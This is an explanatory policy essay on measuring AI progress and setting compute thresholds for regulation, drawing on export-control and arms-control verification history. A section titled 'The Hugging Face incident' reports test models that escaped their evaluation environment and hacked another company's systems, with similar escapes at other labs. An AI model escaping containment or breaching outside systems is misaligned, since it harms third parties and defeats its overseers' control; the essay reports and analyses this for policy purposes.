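Other legislators would start by measuring AI self-improvement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would set no limit, but any limit on growth in capabilities would need such measurements.

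### Measuring autonomy in hours

The best-known candidate measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to a full day or more. They timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Then they gave the tasks to AI models and recorded which tasks each model completed.

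Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results. A simple form of it is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour ones. The curves METR found were a little flatter, so the task length at which a model succeeded 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon.

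The hours measure how long a task takes a person. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for a whole day. The researchers found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

METR calculates error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples from the groups of tasks, the tasks and the attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The range that contains 95 percent of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours.

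A law that required extra safeguards at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have been impossible to apply to that model. The top of the range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is more than two years of progress. American officials put the uncertainty of seismic yield estimates at a factor of two in either direction. That fourfold range was much narrower, but it still led to years of argument.

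METR said that its set of tasks was nearly too easy for the model, so the estimate depended on a small number of long tasks. The remedy is to write more long tasks, but timing how long a person takes on a week-long task takes a week, and often several. Models have improved a great deal since February, which makes the problem worse.

Two inspectors who ran the same tasks in the same way would get similar results, but those results could still be a poor measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, whereas a researcher also has to decide which question is worth a month of work. The time horizon also describes one model, while the speed of research depends on how many copies a company runs, how many chips it has for experiments and how well people and agents work together.

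Asking the researchers how much AI helps them is not a safe substitute. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how useful AI is today. But the gap between belief and measurement matters for a threshold like OpenAI's "High", which depends on how much a model helps.

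### Observed and expected progress

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after seeing internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate November review, published within a week of the assessment, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

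On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold. Anthropic said its finding was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. In February it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research.

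The two findings are compatible, but they use different baselines and measures. METR compared recent progress with a period of about 19 months that was already fast. The 2024 policy used the average from 2018 to 2024 and measured effective compute instead of success on tasks. A doubling by METR's measure might be more or less than a doubling by Anthropic's. A third party could not easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up as well.

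There is a good case for counting expected progress. If research does accelerate, a company that waits for proof will have less time to act. Similarly, the START I treaty counted what a missile could carry because the other side had to plan for what might happen later. But START's negotiators had agreed on the numbers, and anyone could look them up. Two careful forecasters can read the same records and expect different amounts of progress, so a threshold on expected progress does badly on the test of two inspectors.

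It works tolerably for Anthropic because the company applies it to itself, and by declaring the threshold met it takes on burdens it could have postponed. The company's motives may be mixed, since rapid progress also attracts investors. Misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, so the statement carries more weight than a blog post would. A regulator who wanted to restrict an unwilling company would need more than a forecast, and observed progress over a fixed period would be easier to defend in court.

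Neither finding would clearly bring Anthropic under a Californian cap. The company still employs many researchers who direct the work, so its models don't design their successors without human input, even if they have made those successors arrive twice as fast. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators want the cap to apply while people are still involved, they will need to limit the speed of progress or the computation behind it, and say how the state will measure whichever they choose.

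## How a fixed line goes out of date: computer export controls and training compute

If California caps the computation used for AI research, it will need a numerical limit, and such limits go out of date quickly. Between 1995 and 2002, the United States repeatedly raised its limits on exports of fast computers because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. Those limits could only become too low, but a threshold on training compute can also become too high, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

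### Theoretical operations per second

The US government restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

The score of a single processor was roughly its speed multiplied by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it worked on:

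score = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)

The adjustment was 1 for 64-bit processors and two thirds for 32-bit ones. If several processors shared one memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent. A shared-memory machine with four 64-bit processors rated at 1,000 each therefore scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250.

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four groups. It let close allies buy almost anything and sold practically nothing to countries such as Iran and Cuba. The arguments were mostly about a group of roughly 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell these countries a computer above the following limits, in MTOPS:

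| Announced | Military customers | Civil customers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civil limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and the military limit 95-fold. Nearly all of the increase came in the last two and a half years. Before that, the limits had stayed the same for almost four years while chip makers doubled the speed of their processors every 18 months or so. At that rate, a typical machine of July 1999 was between five and six times as fast as one of October 1995.

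A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the 50 countries, even to a civil customer. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that went on sale in August 1999, was above that threshold. The president had already announced a higher threshold, but it did not take effect until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple ran a television commercial showing tanks around the computer and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

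### What the limits were for

The 1995 limits rested largely on a Stanford University study, according to a 1998 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The study found that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and predicted that 7,000 MTOPS computers would be too common by 1997. The government set its civil limit at 7,000. The auditor objected that the government had not properly assessed what countries such as China might do with the machines.

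The limits therefore followed what the government could control rather than how dangerous a computer was. A computer of 7,000 MTOPS was just as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as in 1996, and American laboratories had designed most of their existing nuclear weapons on machines far slower than the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS. The officials who kept raising the limits had a reasonable case, since requiring a licence for a machine on sale in every large city mostly harms the exporter. But each increase also gave up some of the controls' original purpose, and the auditors complained in 2002 that the government still had not fully justified the latest one.

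### Four machines on a network

The counting rule had another weakness that raising the limit could not fix. It added up the processors inside one machine, but not across machines joined by an ordinary network. The four processors in the example scored 3,250 MTOPS in a single box, above the military limit set in 1995. In four boxes connected by cables, they counted as four computers of 1,000 MTOPS each, and anybody could export them.

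In 1994 engineers working for NASA connected 16 ordinary personal computers into a cheap substitute for a supercomputer, and other laboratories copied the design. A hundred machines of 1,000 MTOPS each have a theoretical combined speed of 100,000 MTOPS, more than the January 2001 limit. Such a cluster is slower than one big machine when its processors must constantly exchange results, but it works well on problems that divide into independent parts. In December 2000 the Government Accountability Office concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because machines could be linked in this way, and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

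In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure with "adjusted peak performance". It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by a weight:

performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Vector processors were specialised for scientific calculation, and few companies made them, so governments had a better chance of controlling them. Under the new limit of 0.75, a buyer could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second with ordinary processors before needing a licence, but only about 0.83 trillion with vector processors.

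The weights were a sensible improvement because they separated rare hardware from common hardware. But the new formula still did not add up computers joined by an ordinary network, and it also went out of date. A single Nvidia H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the lower weight it would score about 10, or 13 times the 2006 limit. The government has raised that limit several times and, since 2022, has added separate rules for AI chips.

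Unlike MTOPS limits, training thresholds avoid the cluster problem. A total of 10^26 operations is the same whether a developer uses one machine or 50,000, in one building or five. A developer can hide part of the total but can't lower it by connecting the machines differently. Training thresholds still go out of date, for two reasons that work in opposite directions.

### More models above the line

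Companies keep spending more on training. In March 2023 GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 operations, by outside estimates. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30. For the American threshold, the Center for Data Innovation relays Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030:

200 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.7 in three years, or nearly a doubling every year

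The Center concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this scope creep and says it is why California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. In that review, the state must consider whether "frontier developer" still means companies that "are themselves at the frontier", as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* puts it. A company with the two-hundredth model above 10^26 in 2030 would be hard to describe that way.

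The training compute of the best models has grown just as much. When the 10^26 threshold appeared in October 2023, it was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The threshold was meant to be above every existing model, but within three years a second-rank developer could cross it.

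Epoch's projections depend on budgets for single training runs continuing to grow at the same pace. The count will rise more slowly if more companies use their chips to run experiments or serve customers instead. Even a much lower count, say 80 models by 2030, would be far more than legislators had in mind in 2023.

### Strong models below the line

Developers also learn to do more with the same computation, through better training data, better model designs and better training procedures. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a little under a threefold gain a year. At exactly threefold, a model as able as one that took 10^26 operations would need:

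after one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

after three years: 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

After three years, the model would fall below both the American threshold and the European threshold of 10^25, even though it could do everything the original could.

The estimate is rough. Epoch's plausible range for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference over three years:

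| Computation halves every | Needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The top and bottom figures differ by a factor of about 25, so this method is too imprecise to set an exact line. But every row shows a change in the same direction, and even the slowest rate takes the model well below 10^26.

Epoch measured how well models predict text, using models released up to 2023. Skill at virology or at breaking into computers may not improve at the same rate, and some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. These are better reasons to doubt the estimate than the width of its range. Still, at least one well-known pair of models fits it. DeepSeek's V3 beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests 21 months after GPT-4's release, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for training against an estimated 2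 × 10^25. That is about a sixth of the computation, or a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. However, some of the gain came from distillation, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of another of its models.

California's legislators knew that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models, and they left that gap for later. In the findings at the start of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered more models. The amendments listed in the California Assembly's committee analysis include "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold".

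### Two corrections that pull apart

Officials updating the MTOPS limit only had to decide when to raise it and by how much, but legislators updating a training compute threshold also have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

Suppose that Congress wanted to bring the 2023 threshold up to date in late 2026. If the purpose was to cover only models well beyond anything on the market, the line should again be about five times the largest training run:

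5 × 10^27 operations

If the purpose was to cover any model with the abilities that 10^26 operations would have bought in 2023, the line should be, at a threefold gain a year:

3.7 × 10^24 operations

The second figure is about 1,350 times smaller than the first. In October 2023 both purposes led to the same number, so nobody had to choose between them. A threshold of 10^26 now serves neither well.

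Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense if the concern is that the largest models may be able to do things nobody has seen before, while a falling one makes sense if the concern is particular abilities, which stay just as dangerous when better models appear. After enough years, however, a falling threshold would cover models that a student can train on rented chips, and the government would be in the same position as the officials who tried to license desktop computers.

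### Claude models under 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. If he is right, most of a leading company's models that year did not meet the definition of a frontier model in any of the three state laws.

He gave no figures for individual models, so his statement is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies release small, cheap versions alongside their flagship, and "most" could simply mean that the small versions outnumber the large ones. It would matter much more if Anthropic's strongest models were below the threshold. Outsiders also can't check whether his totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, which California's law counts. His statement is consistent with the estimate of 10^27 for leading models if the flagships are far above the threshold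 and the rest are below it.

The legal effect is limited, because a company needs only one model above 10^26 operations to be a frontier developer. Anthropic would still be one if most of its models fell below that line. But some duties apply to each model. According to the National Law Review's summary of SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier model*. For a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the report would be voluntary, however capable the model was. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could legally stop publishing them for models below the threshold.

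### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that this happened while the models' cyber abilities were being evaluated, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

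California's law on the safety of frontier models, the first in the country, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. State officials said that the case did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law sets two conditions for a report. One is a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the officials were referring to the other.

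The first condition is that the model is a frontier model, which depends on training compute. OpenAI does not publish training totals, so outsiders cannot be certain whether its two models qualified. The definition does not mention release, so it did not matter whether they were on sale.

The second condition is that the event is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face case |
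|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing reported on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
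| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third kind shows the gap most clearly, because the models did escape OpenAI's control but the law still required somebody to be hurt. A lawyer could argue that the episode fits the fourth kind, because OpenAI says its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, and it had designed the tests to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception. But the lawyer would have to show that circumventing a control counts as deceiving the developer, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company deciding for itself whether to report could reasonably conclude that either condition was not met.

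A lower compute threshold would not have changed this result. Even if the line had been 10^25 or 10^20, the event would not have fit the first three descriptions, and whether it fit the fourth would have been just as arguable.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same figure of 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it would have had a much harder argument to make. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed the first one.

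California has since treated the definition of incidents as the problem. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them the recent ones. The recommendations he announced in November include broader incident reporting.

OpenAI had already proposed its own change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording would cover the Hugging Face case but not an escape that stayed within the developer's own network, although by OpenAI's account the models also compromised part of its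 internal research systems. An internal incident of that kind is also a warning, and outsiders are especially unlikely to discover it themselves.

A reporting duty also wouldn't have guaranteed that the public learned of the incidents, because the text of California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had entered. OpenAI notified the European authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either.

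### The argument over 10^25

In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the number on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

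Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that rules meant for advanced systems would also cover smaller and independent developers, at a threshold about 100 times below the leading models. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the expense of complying more easily, so the law might protect them from competition.

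The cost of reaching each line shows how much there is in this. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed in earlier examples, a single training run would cost:

| Operations | Computing cost | Share of a leading model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 1 percent |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 10 percent |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 100 percent |

Many start-ups can raise the $14 million needed for the computing in a training run at 10^25 operations, and the price of computation keeps falling, so it is reasonable to expect start-ups to reach that threshold eventually. If following the rules cost $2 million a year, it would add about 14 percent to the computing bill of a company with one run of that size, compared with about 0.14 percent for a company with one run at 10^27.

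Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that gives every developer above the compute threshold the same duties. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already reserve their heavier duties for larger companies. Under such a rule, a start-up that trains a model with 10^25 operations might only have to publish a report, which would remove most of the burden Sacks describes.

Amodei's case for legislation rests on biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of human control over AI, which are reasons to have a law but don't support any particular threshold. McCandlish's statement supports one more directly. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, a law with the states' threshold would miss most of what Anthropic releases, and probably many of its rivals' models too. The argument is more credible because the company is asking for a rule that would cover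 more of its own products.

Both sides have something to gain, though that doesn't show which is right about the number. Anthropic can afford compliance better than its smaller competitors, and venture capitalists invest in the firms that would bear the cost.

At a threefold efficiency gain each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in about two years and one month, because 3^2.1 ≈ 10. A model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 should therefore be about as able as one trained with 10^26 in late 2024, shortly before Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 operations. The 2026 model could be far behind the leaders, as Sacks says, and still have been among the best in the world two years earlier, as Anthropic says.

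Whether a model like that still needs special rules depends on whether the best models of early 2025 were dangerous. Anyone who agreed with Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 has a reason to want some duties at 10^25 today. But the evidence of danger was thin then, and the later laboratory trial with novices did little to strengthen it. Models of similar ability can also now be downloaded for free, which reduces what a rule for new ones could achieve. On this evidence, light duties such as reporting can defensibly start at 10^25, but it is a poor threshold for expensive ones.

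### Dropping the compute line

Some critics would drop the numerical threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. One reason it gives is that two models with the same abilities can fall under different rules only because one company trained more efficiently.

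The Center also lists ways of using a large model to make one that needs less compute. Distillation is a real gap, but quantization and pruning are less of a problem than the Center suggests. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, and pruning removes the least useful parameters. Under the state laws, the original training run still counts toward the smaller model's total, so a developer's own frontier model remains a frontier model after the developer compresses it.

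The 2026 executive order already relies on classified tests instead of a compute figure. That may work in a voluntary programme with a few large companies. Under a law with penalties, a developer would want to know whether a model will be subject to special duties before spending $139 million on it, and no test can establish that in advance. Tests of the finished model also have all the weaknesses that companies have encountered with their own capability thresholds.

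The history of MTOPS partly supports the critics, since the outdated measure stayed in use for more than five years after the auditors had called it invalid. But when the Commerce Department replaced it in 2006, it chose another measure of speed. For some sales, the department asked buyers to show what the computer would be used for, but officials could not do that for every server. They still needed a quantity that an exporter could calculate from a specification sheet.

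An AI regulator similarly needs a way to find the models worth testing. Without a compute threshold, it would have to use another method, such as asking every developer or waiting for a company to volunteer. A threshold is an easy way to list these models, even when it is several years old and includes too many. The regulator would still need the power to add smaller models, as the European Commission can, when it learns about them from tests, incidents or whistleblowers.

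## Making the count checkable

A compute threshold can identify the models worth testing only if developers report their compute totals truthfully. Arms control negotiators had a similar problem, since neither side could see inside the other's silos and bombers. They addressed it partly by requiring states to modify their weapons so that outsiders could count them.

### Weapons built to be counted

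In the early 1980s the United States began arming some of its B-52G bombers with cruise missiles. SALT II counted these bombers differently from other B-52Gs, but the two looked alike from above. The US Air Force added a curved fairing where each wing met the body on the missile-carrying bombers, so that Soviet satellites could tell them from the others.

START I applied the same idea to missiles in sealed canisters. The treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor requires each type of land-based missile to have canisters distinguishable from those of other types. Each side could also ask the other to open the roofs of garages for mobile launchers so satellites could photograph what was inside. New START kept the older ban on concealing weapons from satellites, with exceptions for covers at missile bases and for weather shelters.

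Satellite photographs can't show whether a missile seen today is the same one seen last week. Under START I, missiles for mobile launchers therefore carried unique identifiers, much like serial numbers, as the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* describes. New START extended the identifiers to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each country also had to notify the other when it moved one. If inspectors found missile 1047 at a repair plant while the shared database listed it in a silo, Russia would have had to explain the difference.

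### One inspection, from declaration to count

Suppose American inspectors want to check a Russian base with 30 missile silos. The procedure comes mostly from New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*.

The team flies to an agreed airport, and within four hours its leader names the base it will inspect. Russia then has one hour to restrict activity there. Missiles and any closed vehicles big enough to hold one may not leave, and crews may not open a silo or start work on warheads.

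At the base, Russian officers state how many warheads each of the 30 missiles carries. The Americans choose a missile to check only after hearing these numbers, so Russia has to commit to all 30 before it knows which one will be checked. The Americans choose silo 17, which has a declared count of three.

The inspectors use a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they are at the right silo. Russia supplies the receiver, but the inspectors have already tested it at two known locations and sealed it in a case. Its reading must be within 12 seconds of arc (about 370 metres in latitude) of the declared position.

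The inspectors watch from within 50 metres while the crew opens the silo and removes the front of the missile, which holds the warheads. They look inside the vehicle that will carry this section, follow the vehicle to a viewing room and check that the room is empty. The crew then covers each warhead out of the inspectors' sight while the inspectors guard or seal the exits.

Each inspector may then look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. They see three covered cones, which confirms the number of warheads without revealing their design. Afterwards they search the room for a fourth warhead.

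A large enough cover could hide two warheads, so inspectors may measure rigid covers before the crew fits them. For the older SS-25 missile, the two governments had agreed on extra measurements and seals, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

If there is a fourth object on the platform and the Russians say it isn't nuclear, they can prove it with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons. They first measure the natural background at least 50 metres away and calculate a comparison number:

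comparison number = background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The object passes if the average of two readings is 140 or less. A higher average goes into the inspection report, and the governments have to resolve the matter.

Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year in this way. If one missile in five carried an undeclared warhead and the inspectors chose at random, their chance of finding at least one would be:

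1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent

If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to 18 percent. The inspections were therefore a good deterrent to large-scale cheating but a weak one to small-scale cheating, which would have mattered less.

The Heritage Foundation called this system "not even a pale reflection" of the one in START I, which allowed 28 inspections a year against New START's 18. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that ten of the 18 did the work of two older inspections each, and that Russia had 35 sites to inspect, while START I had covered 70 in four countries. It also quoted Admiral Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per site. The raw numbers show a smaller increase:

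28 ÷ 70 = 0.40 inspections per site

18 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.51 inspections per site

Mullen's figure is right only if the ten combined inspections count double. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### What inspectors learn besides the count

The covers protected the design of the warheads, but most things a state might want to limit have no such simple cover. A deal has to make one side's arming visible enough for the other to trust that it is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that this visibility can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

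They set this out in a mathematical model. Without its discount for future payoffs, the condition for a state not to cheat is roughly:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ net gain expected from cheating

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is the value of avoiding an arms race or war. The bracket is the chance that the other side learns of the cheating, since in the model everyone learns of a successful attempt.

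Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is worth 10 and a cheater expects to gain 4. If satellites alone give a τ of 20 percent, the left side is 2.8, which is less than the expected gain, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspectors raise τ to 80 percent, the left side rises to 8.2 and the deal can last. But if the inspectors also learn how to win a war with few losses, their government has a reason to abandon the deal and the inspected state has a reason not to sign it.

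Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to such sites, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had weapons to hide.

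Coe and Vaynman think the naval treaties between the world wars succeeded because spies could watch shipyards, which made inspectors unnecessary. They quote the British Admiralty's view in 1932 that any large excess over the tonnage limits would be easy to detect. The Admiralty was too confident, because Japan's Mogami cruisers, built later, were 29 percent heavier than declared. Coe and Vaynman's theory also fits badly with the failure to ban MIRVs, since satellites and radar could have monitored a ban on flight tests.

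The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can make inspections expose fewer secrets. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It settled for access to a single Soviet production plant and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

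### Where a training cluster belongs

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. One variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

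| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: little or no inspection, but little needed |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections, which states accept | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the ban on biological weapons, and it has major verification problems. They expect military AI to fall there too, and attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges".

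Their data leave out components and means of production, so they don't cover training clusters. Military and civilian work can run on the same chips in a cluster, which makes the two uses almost impossible to tell apart. However, a compute threshold doesn't require anyone to separate them, because 10^26 operations count the same for an army and a chatbot company. Inspectors only need to tell large training runs from other computing, which is hard from outside the building but more feasible with access.

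How integrated a frontier cluster is depends on whether inspectors look at the building or at the work inside. Frontier clusters are rare, expensive and separate from most other industry, as nuclear plants are. But a single cluster may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency at the same time. Counting its chips is therefore much like nuclear inspection, while examining what they compute moves inspectors towards the dead zone.

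In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) says that many new military technologies can't be counted or inspected at all, and prefers informal commitments for AI, such as a promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. This argument applies better to AI models than to chips.

### Four ways to check a compute total

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed survey of the options. It assumes that a government with large resources is trying to cheat. Its estimates of the tools' readiness date from November 2024, so some may have advanced since.

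| Tool | What it would show | How ready it was | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most computation a site could do | Usable at once, if inspectors get in | Locations and national computing capacity |
| Power use | Whether the chips are busy | Easy to measure, hard to interpret if the owner wants to deceive | Breakdowns and the timing of large projects |
| Workload records | What the chips did, and so the total | Good checks need a computing centre that both sides trust | Training methods, customers, perhaps military work |
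| Hardware attestation | A signed statement of where a chip is or what it did | Mostly needed years of research | In principle, nothing more |

An inventory is most useful for ruling out sites. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, so a regulator could ignore much smaller sites if each worked alone. But several sites can share a training run, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites.

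Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key.

Power readings would show how heavily a site's chips are being used. With cooling and other equipment, 50,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts when busy. Readings of 20 megawatts for a month are good evidence against a big training run, but readings of 70 don't show what the chips are being used for.

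Workload records could fill that gap. A data center would keep a log of its jobs, and inspectors would re-run a sample to see whether the results match. The owner doesn't have to explain every job, only enough of them that the unexplained hours couldn't add up to a violation. For one site with 50,000 chips over 90 days, the figures are:

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours

108 million − 69 million = 39 million

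The owner would need to account for a little over 39 million hours, or about 36 percent of the total. This is much harder for a whole country. Ten such sites run for about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year, and the country would need to account for more than 98 percent of them. As countries build more data centers, a fixed threshold requires more complete records.

Hardware attestation would let the machine produce the evidence. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared job. A case around both destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

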